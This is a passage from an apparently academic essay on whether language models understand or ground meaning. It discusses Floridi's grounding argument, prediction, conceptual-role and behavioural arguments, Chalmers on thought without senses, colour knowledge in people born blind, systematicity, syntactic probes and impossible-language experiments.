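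They name several things she brings: she has seen and touched objects, causal chains connect those objects to her mental states, and other people can ask her to justify what she says. They say these kinds of grounding reinforce one another in people, but they don't say which are necessary. This matters because a small child who points at the moon and says "moon" has connected the word to the thing, though she can hardly justify what she says.

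They also anticipate the objection that a network's internal states may track real features of the world. They reply that this tracking is still parasitic on the human texts, and that "inheritance is not possession". They give much the same answer to those who derive meaning from the relations among internal states, and to those who distinguish five kinds of grounding and think a model could have most of them. This reply is stronger than the diagram because it allows for whatever researchers may find inside the models. However, most of what anyone knows about distant places and past centuries is inherited too. To exclude the model, they have to show that inherited knowledge needs a base of first-hand experience, which they assume without argument in the diagram.

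Their claim that hallucinations are inevitable has a similar gap. By their own definition, a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, even though it had no experience of anything, and their framework has a term, "complete soundness", for a model that is sound in every situation. People with plenty of experience also say unsupported things every day. The missing arrow and the failed inclusion are therefore separate, and a further premise has to link them. They link them with the premise that a model can't tell a plausible string from a true one because it has no independent way to check. This is a good reason to expect mistakes where texts are scarce or contradictory, but a much weaker one where textbooks agree, as they do on photosynthesis.

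Their last argument here appeals to simplicity. They say we should not attribute understanding to a system if statistical pattern-matching adequately explains its behaviour. But the rule about beads explains everything Menace does, and Floridi still counts it as an adaptive agent at the level of the tournament. He lets agency depend on the level of description but doesn't do the same for understanding. He may have a good reason to treat the two differently, but it can't be simplicity, which would count equally against Menace's agency.

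### The eye and the camera

Floridi and colleagues argue that giving the model a camera would not supply the missing arrow, because it would only add to *C*. In their view, a digital image is a representation that people made with a device and encoded in pixels, so a model that links the word "Paris" to a cluster of pixels has found a pattern between two sets of representations. They say the same about a robot's sensor readings.

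But the eye encodes things too. The retina turns light into nerve impulses, which are all the brain receives from it. If encoded signals can't connect a system to the world, people have no connection to it either. Floridi and colleagues must therefore distinguish the eye from the camera by something other than encoding.

One candidate is that people make cameras. But people also make cochlear implants, which turn sound from a microphone into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve, and nobody thinks an implant user's word "birdsong" has lost its connection to birds. Another candidate is that people choose what to photograph. This is true of most pictures in a training set, but a robot's own camera records whatever is in front of it. That recording is hard to count as part of *C*, which they define as human-authored content.

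Floridi and colleagues also say that human perception is continuous and bound up with movement and social life. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. They cite Jones, Bergen and Trott, who found that models trained on images are sensitive to some features of pictures but diverge from people over what objects can be used for. They also cite Carta and colleagues, who trained language models in interactive environments and improved the match between language and action within a limited domain. Wu and colleagues found that a matching scene raised the probability of the right word by more than word statistics alone would predict. Floridi and colleagues answer that the scene is one more representation. These results would fit the view that the systems have a little grounding and could have more, but Floridi and colleagues hold that they have none.

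The remaining possibility is that the arrow *x* stands for conscious experience. They contrast "representational" systems with "experiential" ones and say that robots process representations instead of having the access to the world that human perception gives. A camera clearly doesn't supply conscious experience just by producing pixels. But the argument then assumes that the machine isn't conscious and that words can't refer to things without consciousness, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts either assumption.

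Formally, the arrow takes a state to the worlds compatible with that state. This definition doesn't mention consciousness, and one could define such an arrow for a thermometer. If the thermometer reads 20 degrees, the compatible worlds are those in which the temperature nearby is about 20 degrees, plus those in which the thermometer is broken. The formal definition therefore lets far too many things have the arrow. But if the arrow is defined as experience instead, mathematics can't show that a system lacks it.

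Floridi and colleagues concede that it is philosophically contentious whether sufficiently sophisticated contact with the world through sensors and movement could one day amount to grounding. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that anything a sensor delivers is only more content, because if all sensor data belong in *C*, better sensors can't help. Anyone who thinks they might help has to say what those sensors must be able to do.

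Another of their arguments is close to Browning and LeCun's point that chatbots are not bound by norms. Floridi and colleagues hold that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can ask the speaker to defend. A model in reinforcement learning doesn't treat a bad rating as a reason that it could accept or reject. When a chatbot writes that Paris is the capital of France, Alice is responsible for the claim if she passes it on. They therefore say that language models can hallucinate but can't really lie. The models may be "a new kind of stochastic agents" without being able to ground symbols. The argument supports the view that the models lack intentional agency, but it establishes that their words don't refer to anything only if reference requires accountability.

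### One question at a time

The limits that Floridi and colleagues list for their analysis restrict its conclusion more than they acknowledge. The diagram covers only one prompt and one reply, from a model whose training is over. They think this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because repeating ungrounded steps doesn't produce grounding. That is true if every step is ungrounded, but an AI agent that acts, observes the result and tries again takes in new input at each step, and whether such a step is grounded is what is in dispute.

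They treat tools the same way. When a model runs a search, executes code or queries a database, the result enters the diagram as more content. This is reasonable for an encyclopaedia search, since people wrote the entries, but less so for a measurement. Suppose an agent controls a laboratory oven and reads from a sensor that the oven is at 184 degrees. No author has written that down. If the reading isn't in *C*, the agent's true report is a hallucination by their definition. If it is in *C*, then *C* contains information that came from the world without passing through a human author, and it is no longer true that people had already grounded everything the system has.

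The conclusion holds for a model trained only on text and answering from memory, in the modest sense that all its information about the world came through what people wrote. An analysis of an agent with instruments would have to follow what happens over many steps. Floridi's own method supports this, because even Menace showed no sign of learning at the level of a single game.

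## The opposing case: that text can be enough

People who think text can supply what language models are said to lack can accept that all of a text-only model's information about the world came from human writers, but they deny that the model therefore understands nothing. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The three main arguments for this view start from different ideas of what understanding is, so one can fail while another succeeds.

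### The argument from prediction

According to this argument, a system that predicts text well across many situations must encode whatever produced the text. Suppose a detective novel ends with "The murderer can only be the" and one more word. The murderer left small bootprints in the snow. The niece owns small boots, but she lent them to the cook in chapter three, so the last word is "cook". A model that relied on how often the novel mentions each suspect might give "cook" a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A model that tracked who had the boots might give it 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.1. Because training reduces this penalty, it favours the model that tracks the boots.

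A network could instead memorise the ending. But as with the map of the island, memorising doesn't help with anything new. A procedure for keeping track of who has what is useful in every story, and in court reports and family letters. A finite network can rely less on stored answers as the texts become more varied.

Part of the argument is mathematically certain. Let *X* be the text so far, *Y* the next token and *S* whatever the network keeps of *X*. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor can achieve with the whole text, and *H*(*Y* | *S*) is the lowest it can achieve with *S* alone. Then

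*H*(*Y* | *S*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*) ≥ 0

and the difference is zero only if *S* preserves everything in the text that bears on the next token. A perfect predictor must therefore respond to the loan of the boots. But *S* could be the text itself, word for word, so the mathematics doesn't require anything like a picture of the evening of the murder. For that, one has to add that reconstructing the situation is the cheapest way for a network of limited size to respond correctly to so many different texts. This is plausible, but only experiments on the networks' internal states can establish it.

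Real models are not perfect predictors, and training pushes them only weakly to work out the plot. Naming the murderer correctly reduces the penalty by about 2.2, but only once in perhaps 100,000 tokens, so a network gains far more from learning grammar and stock phrases. It may also rely on a simpler clue, such as that the first suspect is rarely guilty. One could test which clue a model used by rewriting chapter three so that the niece lends her boots to the gardener, and seeing whether the answer changes.

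Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They also cite a 1980 paper by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. For example, one photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two taken a moment apart show its position, direction and speed. Text is a much messier record than a series of measurements, but Piantadosi and Hill think it plausible that a learner could infer some properties of meaning from it. They say that, at the very least, intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover.

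Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often placed the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where one belongs. The ions had helped to shape the proteins in that data, so the data contained indirect evidence of them.

However, a text reflects first what its writer believes. A model that best predicted medieval astronomy books would put the earth at the centre of the universe. Piantadosi and Hill accordingly say that text gives clues to the concepts of the people who wrote it. A model can learn about the world itself only where the writers were right, or where their mistakes leave some evidence of the truth.

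The argument also leaves open how much text a model would need. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, accepts that enough data and parameters should in theory produce a system that people can't distinguish from a human by exchanging messages, but he doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to get there. By the age of five, an average American child has heard between ten and fifty million words. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, at least 6,000 times as many.

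If the argument is sound, it refutes Browning and LeCun's claim that text-only training leaves understanding shallow however long it continues, at least for matters that leave enough of a trace in text. It would also refute a claim by Floridi and colleagues that a language model learns only patterns in how people describe things, not patterns in the things themselves, since who had the boots is a fact about the evening in the story, not about its wording. But it would not refute their main claim. They agree that human writing mirrors the structure of the world and that a model can exploit this, but deny that exploiting it amounts to understanding.

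### The argument from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill answer that denial with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a term's meaning depends on how it relates to other terms in a person's thinking. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp might be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody has thought of all the possible stamps, so knowing the word can't consist in knowing which things it applies to. People know instead that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, most people can't say what force ultimately is, but *f* = *ma* means something to them because they know how force, mass and acceleration are related.

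On this view, a model has part of the meaning of "stamp" once its internal states relate stamps in the right way to payment, letters and delivery. Nobody can rule this out from the model's training data or design, since these may not reveal how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Lample and colleagues, who took word representations that networks had learned from separate texts in different languages and lined them up by their shape alone. They could then translate between the languages without being told which words matched, because the relations around a word were distinctive enough to identify its counterpart.

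But similarity is only one kind of relation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so a map of word similarities may place them close together, but someone who concludes that a drink is cold because it is hot doesn't understand either word. Lining up two vocabularies is therefore weaker evidence of meaning than drawing the right conclusions from sentences.

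Floridi and colleagues reply that Piantadosi and Hill confuse the question of whether language models have systematic relations among their representations with the question of whether those relations amount to the kind of meaning people have. Floridi and colleagues think the answer to the first is obviously yes, but the answer to the second is no, because human conceptual roles are themselves grounded in perception and in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

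The part about perception could be a claim about where human concepts come from or about what they consist of. If it is about where they come from, it doesn't refute the argument, because two people may understand the rules of chess equally well even if one learned them by playing and the other from a book. It is stronger as a claim about what concepts consist of, because part of knowing what "cat" means is being ready to say "that's a cat" on seeing one, which a text-only model can't do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even theories that explain meaning through inference require some interaction with the world.

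But on this second reading, the model lacks only part of each word's role, perhaps a large part for "cat" and a small one for "treaty" or "prime number". Piantadosi and Hill already accept this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They also think meaning grows by degrees, as the meaning of "water" did when people discovered its chemical composition. To show that the models have no meaning at all, Floridi and colleagues must also claim that the perceptual part of the system gives the rest its meaning. They come close to making that claim when they discuss Guy Dove, who argues that human thought, too, depends partly on language alone. They answer that people can think this way only because they have an embodied foundation.

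Gubelmann argues that training on human feedback already brings language models into practices governed by norms, and that their words have meaning through use. Floridi and colleagues distinguish taking part in a practice from being something that people use in it. This distinction again makes meaning depend on accountability, but the words of someone who refuses to answer for anything he says still have meaning.

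If meaning is conceptual role, and the models' internal states have enough of the right relations to one another, then Floridi is wrong that the models work only on the form of a text. Browning and LeCun would be right about only some subjects, since a text-only model might understand contract law deeply and surfing hardly at all.

### The argument from behaviour

Some defenders of the models argue from the models' behavior rather than from a theory of meaning. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes conversations with Google's LaMDA. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA correctly said that the bottle had broken. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA said that the violin had broken. In another story, Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves, and Bob hides them under a cushion.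 LaMDA said that Alice would look in the drawer, so it distinguished what she believed from what was true. Agüera y Arcas argues that unless someone can say how "real" understanding differs from "fake" understanding, we should drop the idea of fake understanding.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires. They start from what they consider a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic, they reason, knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that they remain neutral on whether the models are conscious.

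One objection is that similar behaviour can have different causes. Moore imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible input. A system that looked up its replies in this table would pass any conversational test, yet few people would say it understood. A person who blurts out the right answer without thinking hasn't understood the question either.

Cappelen and Dever have an answer, because they think behaviour is evidence of a mind but doesn't constitute one. A man found standing over a corpse with a knife may be innocent, but it is still reasonable to suspect him. The table is an even more remote possibility. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of 100 tokens, so nobody could build one. Agüera y Arcas can't give the same answer if he thinks understanding is nothing more than what tests reveal.

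The more serious worry is that training selected language models for writing what people write, including the sentences in which people show that they understand. Suppose that a person who understands a question has a 95% chance of answering it correctly and one who doesn't has a 5% chance. If we start out undecided, a correct answer should make us 95% confident that the person understands. But suppose a model without understanding would still have a 60% chance, because similar questions and answers were in its training data. Then the same correct answer should make us only about 61% confident that the model understands. These numbers are invented, but the same answer can be good evidence about a person and poor evidence about a model. BERT is a real example, since it succeeded by picking up on words like "not".

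New questions are better evidence, and Agüera y Arcas says no web page had described his accidents with the bowling ball. But many pages describe breaking bottles, and the story about the glasses closely follows a test psychologists have given to children since the 1980s. He also admits that LaMDA's replies were sometimes nonsensical. A few successful conversations can't show how reliable it was, although one could measure this by asking many new questions and counting the correct answers.

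Cappelen and Dever think it is equally wrong to infer from a system's mistakes that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a fair objection to Floridi's use of the riddle about Laura's mother. Cappelen and Dever also reject inferring "it only completes text" from "it completes text", since a van Gogh painting is pigment in oil but also much else. A critic may reply that text prediction explains everything the system does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has granted that the system understands them, and if it doesn't, the critic has simply assumed that the system doesn't understand them. This answer overlooks that the critic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing the word "Paris" after a certain question, and offer to explain that.

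The inference from answering questions to having intentions and goals is also open to doubt. Menace, the matchbox machine, makes winning moves, but nobody infers that it intends to win. The inference works only if the chatbot's answers are already actions in the full sense, which critics deny. Cappelen and Dever recognise that an opponent can reverse the argument and conclude that ChatGPT never really answered anything because it has no goals. Browning and LeCun could argue this way, since they hold that a chatbot has no goals of its own in a conversation.

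If the argument is sound, it counts most strongly against Floridi, because a system that answers questions with understanding isn't acting without intelligence. Cappelen and Dever's version would also refute Browning and LeCun's claim about goals. It is weaker against their claim that the models' understanding is shallow, since they already grant the models some understanding and passing a test doesn't show how deep it goes.

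### Can something think without senses?

Floridi and colleagues think that human thought needs an embodied foundation. In his address *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) considers whether all thought needs one. He quotes critics, including Browning and LeCun, whose views suggest the argument that language models don't think because thought requires senses and they have none. Chalmers rejects the premise that thought requires senses.

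Chalmers's main example is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The idea seems coherent, so Chalmers holds that such a being is possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. He considers several possible reasons, including the theories that concepts are made of sensory material and that thinking involves the body. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on the senses or the body, but not that all do.

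A pure thinker could also think about itself, causes and the abstract structure of a possible world. Chalmers doubts that it could fully grasp "red", "painful" or how to ride a bicycle, and he is unsure about space. If it could exchange text with people, it could learn much more, including history and science, but it would still understand "red" only partly.

Chalmers argues only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, not that they do think. Someone who agrees with Floridi might object that Chalmers has imagined a device that rearranges symbols and simply called this thinking. A critic can also reject the rule he relies on, that what seems conceivable is possible until someone shows otherwise. But the critic would then have to explain why a thinker needs a body to prove something about prime numbers.

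If Chalmers is right, Floridi and colleagues can't conclude from the missing experience arrow alone that a model understands nothing. His view weakens Browning and LeCun's argument less, because the bicycle example in his list of limits is much like their surfer example.

Chalmers also reports that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on standardised tests such as law exams. This counts against the idea that training on images gives a model a generally deeper understanding than text can, although law exams are a poor test of such understanding.

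### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth provide a partial test of these claims, because they can't have learned about colour by sight. According to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), the idea that they could never truly understand colour goes back to John Locke. On this view, they might learn that tomatoes are "red", but only as an arbitrary fact.

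Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* that blind participants, like sighted ones, understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also made similar inferences about kinds of object that were new to them, so they weren't just repeating facts they had heard. Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society, considers it almost certain that this knowledge came from language. Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts.

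But blind people's knowledge differs from sighted people's. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which both groups judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, judged red heavier than yellow, though less strongly. Brain responses differ too. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf* cites a study in which blind adults' brains responded to words like "rainbow" differently from both abstract words like "freedom" and words for things they could perceive,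 like "rain".

These findings count against Browning and LeCun's argument if it means that language can't convey an understanding of visual things. They also partly support the weaker claim that language is an inefficient source of that understanding, since even after years of conversation, blind participants' judgements about animals didn't fully match those of sighted people.

People born blind don't refute Floridi and colleagues, because they can still touch a banana, feel the warmth of the sun and ask a friend what goes with a green shirt. Helen Keller, whom Agüera y Arcas quotes on her private scheme of colours, linked one kind of red to warm blood and pink to a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. But as Chalmers points out, she had touch, taste and smell, and she hadn't been born blind or deaf. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks it very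 likely that such a person would never learn to think, at least with human biology and present medicine. People born blind show that someone can have a concept without the sense usually tied to it, but they can't show whether someone could have a whole system of concepts without any senses.

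## Do language models represent the structure of language?

People who learn about colour from conversation have to understand how sentences are structured. Critics from linguistics and symbolic AI doubt that neural networks represent this structure. Their best-known argument dates from 1988.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) were arguing about human minds, not machines. They observed that abilities with language come in related groups, a pattern they called systematicity. For example, any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. If people learned languages from an enormous phrase book, someone might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

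Grammar explains why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If a speaker knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then the verb "loves" and the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" are enough to form four sentences, including "John loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn say the same about thoughts. They argue that nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, and that the best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. This explanation also requires each part to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. "Brown cow" meets this requirement, since every brown cow is brown and is a cow, but the idiom "kicked the bucket" doesn't.

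Fodor and Pylyshyn found nothing in the neural networks of the 1980s that could serve as the parts of a thought. A network might represent John's love for the girl by switching on three units, one for John as lover, one for loving and one for the girl as beloved. But the network need not also have a unit for John as beloved, and if it does, only the researchers' labels connect the two units for John. Such a network could represent that John loves the girl and be unable to represent that the girl loves John, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind isn't a network of this kind.

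They didn't claim that no network could behave systematically. A network can carry out the operations of a symbol system, just as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for network theories of the mind, which either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a symbol system, and so offer no alternative to one. This is a problem for a psychologist who wants to do without symbols, but not for a defender of language models, because a language model that implemented a symbol system would have the structured representations that critics say it lacks.

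### Built in or learned?

Browning and LeCun addressed this question in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* in June 2022, two months before their essay on the limits of language. They accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, for instance to work out that (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 while 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they think a network can learn to do this from examples, without programmers building it in. On the view they favour, people learned it too. Humans invented symbols to cooperate and communicate, and mental calculation derives from public practices like written mathematics. On this view, a hand-built symbol module would only force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. So when Browning says that language models lack something, he doesn't mean built-in symbols.

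Browning and LeCun admitted that the networks of 2022 were unreliable. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt. But when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. It could give many properties to one object but had trouble keeping the properties of two objects apart. This is much the same problem as keeping track of who bit whom in a sentence. Browning and LeCun thought further progress might well overcome it.

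Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist they were criticising, replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He argued that how a system acquired a mechanism is a separate question from what the mechanism is. A network that learns to manipulate symbols combines a network with symbols, and "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". Marcus also denied having said that symbol manipulation must be innate. He thinks a system could in principle learn it, although he considers this unlikely in people, partly because infants generalise abstract patterns beyond the examples they have heard. But if it is learned, he says, something else that makes it possible to learn must be innate. The convolutional network, LeCun's most famous invention, learns efficiently because its built-in wiring restricts what it can learn.

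Much of this disagreement is about the word "hybrid". Browning and LeCun can accept that something is innate, since every network has an architecture and a learning procedure before training. The claim becomes controversial only when someone specifies what must be innate, and Marcus leaves that open. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already used one candidate, a mechanism that lets information at one position in a text direct the network's attention to another position. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this to looking up an address in a computer's memory, an operation central to symbolic computing.

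Researchers still disagree about whether such networks learn to manipulate symbols reliably. Marcus thought they didn't, and cited Google's Minerva, which had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. That example is now outdated, and in any case a failure at arithmetic is weak evidence about grammar.

### Usage and grammar

Noam Chomsky and his colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what speakers actually do with it. The sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" shows the difference. By the rules of English, it means that the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved, but hardly anyone can follow it. Chomskyans explain that speakers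 know the rules but run out of memory when they apply them.

A language model learns from and predicts performance, meaning the language people actually produce. But how likely a sentence is doesn't determine whether it is grammatical, because grammatical sentences can be rare and errors can be common. On this view, a language model imitates how people use language but lacks the grammar behind that use.

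Children also learn from performance, though, since they hear only what the people around them say. Bever and colleagues answer that children are born with a universal grammar, which allows so few options that a small amount of speech is enough to choose among them. Their objection therefore depends on whether a learner without this inheritance can get from usage to grammar. It might, given enough text, because grammar helped to produce the usage and so left evidence in it. Bever and colleagues also complain that nobody knows how trained networks do what they do, but probes are one way to find out.

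### Reading a parse tree from activations

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for grammatical structure. Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that bit the postman slept", the tree links "dog" to "slept", "bit" to "dog", and "postman" to "bit".

The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" and "slept" are five words apart in the sentence but one link apart in the tree, while "postman" and "slept" are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart in the tree. The full set of distances determines the links, because a link joins two words exactly when their distance is 1. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) gives a proof that distances and trees correspond in this way.

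A network's activations for a word are a list of numbers, so one can treat them as the coordinates of a point. Let *h*ᵢ be the point for word *i*. Its coordinates contain much besides grammar, so the probe first applies a matrix *B*, which can stretch some directions and ignore others. It then measures the squared distance between two words:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts only *B*, not the language model, until the squared distances match the tree distances in a collection of analysed sentences as closely as possible. The same *B* is used for every sentence. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the directions that *B* picks out the "syntactic subspace".

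Squaring the distances lets them add up along a path. Suppose the steps from "slept" to "dog" and from "dog" to "bit" each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from "slept" to "bit" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of links between the two words.

With invented readings, the result for four of the words might look like this:

| Pair of words | Links apart in the tree | Probe's reading |
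|---|---|---|
| dog, slept | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog, bit | 1 | 1.1 |
| bit, postman | 1 | 1.2 |
| bit, slept | 2 | 1.8 |
| dog, postman | 2 | 2.1 |
| postman, slept | 3 | 2.7 |

To recover the tree, a standard procedure called Prim's algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the remaining word nearest to one already in the tree. Starting from "dog", it adds "slept" at 0.9, then "bit" at 1.1, then "postman", which is 1.2 from "bit". These are the right links, although none of the measured distances was exact.

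If a probe recovers trees well, researchers usually infer that the model encodes syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) questions this inference. A probe might rely on the meanings of words instead, since dogs and biting go together whatever the grammar. Nonsense words remove this clue, so the paper tests probes on "Jabberwocky" sentences, such as "the glorp bit the wug".

The distances also leave out who did what to whom, which matters most for systematicity. In both "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog", each noun is one link from "bit" and two links from the other noun, so even a perfect reading of the distances would not show who bit whom. They don't show which of two linked words depends on the other either, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to read how deep each word is in the tree, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic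 Formalisms?* (2020) explains. But "dog" and "postman" are equally deep, so depth doesn't show who bit whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the squared distances were designed to represent whether a link exists, but not its type or direction. It proposes a polar coordinate system, which uses angles as well as distances.

Researchers still use the method. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how the tree builds up from layer to layer. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains the probe on ordinary trees and compares its distances across different types of clause, to look for structure that the ordinary trees don't contain. But a probe alone can't show whether the network uses the structure.

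### Learning to recombine new words

One can test systematicity directly by teaching a system new words and asking it to combine them. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with people and with a small transformer. They invented a language in which each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles:

- "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue.
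- "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates the words on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of whatever comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

Each of the 25 participants got a different assignment of words to meanings, saw 14 examples, and then responded to 10 new instructions. They were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

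Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own random rules, so it couldn't succeed by memorising what any word meant. They then froze its weights and tested it on the language they had given to people, which was not in its training set. It was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on the longer answers. The most systematic of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it gave its best answer instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities.

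The closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni wanted the network to imitate people and mixed typical human mistakes into its training at about the rate people make them. A comparison with a network of the same design but ordinary training is more informative. In one part of SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "walk twice", the training data contained a single example of how to "jump", and the test required new combinations such as "jump around right twice". The ordinary network got 99.27% of these wrong, while the network trained with Lake and Baroni's method got 0.22% wrong.

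Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same architecture can be almost completely unsystematic. They could add that the experiment doesn't explain why human thought has to be systematic. But the charge against language models is that they lack the capacity for systematicity, which is false of any network that has acquired it through practice.

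Even with this practice, the network got everything wrong on a part of SCAN that required longer answers than it had trained on, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. On these benchmarks, it could put new words into familiar structures but couldn't handle the new structures. It also wasn't a language model, since it had only about 1.4 million weights and was specially trained on invented languages. Lake and Baroni thought systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4. By 2025, Lake, Griffiths and their co-authors considered the evidence on large language models more positive. They thought the gap between networks and people remained but was smaller than ever before.

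### Languages that no child could learn

Another Chomskyan argument concerns languages that people can't learn. The rules of human languages depend on how words group into phrases. Linguists know of no language whose rules depend on counting words, such as one that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns both kinds of language equally well, they argue, we can learn nothing about human language from it. Raising children on an impossible language would be unethical, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, but researchers can train a network on one.

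In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on altered versions of English. They shuffled each sentence in some versions, reversed all or part of it in others, and in others moved a marker for singular or plural from directly after the verb to four words later. They trained five models on each version and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Models trained on English reached lower perplexities in fewer steps than models trained on the altered versions.

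The hardest version gave every sentence its own random word order. A random order adds information that no learner could predict, so this difficulty is no evidence of a preference for human languages. Ten different words have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling a ten-word sentence could multiply even a perfect predictor's perplexity by up to the tenth root of that number, or about 4.5. Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, similarly objects that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are more complex or random. He adds that models learn other impossible languages easily, which he thinks is enough to refute them as models of human learning.

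Reversal is a fairer test. A reversed sentence contains the same information as the original, so a perfect predictor would have the same overall perplexity on both, and any difference must come from the learner. The results on reversal conflict. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Hebrew and Finnish, and on six altered versions of each. The natural language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, ordinary text was no easier to learn than fully reversed text.

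*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 predicted ordinary text better than altered text. Near the end of training, its average loss per token (lower is better) was 0.83 for ordinary text, 1.63 for a version with an unnatural negation rule and 1.81 for reversed text. The researchers had expected no difference, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result, but they trained only one model on each version.

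Ziv and colleagues used a different tokenization method, amount of text and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues. They admit that these choices could have affected the results, but reply that a good measure of human-like biases shouldn't be so sensitive to them. Some of their impossible languages are also only slightly altered. One just swaps the first and third words of each sentence, so it isn't surprising that GPT-2 learned it about as easily as the original.

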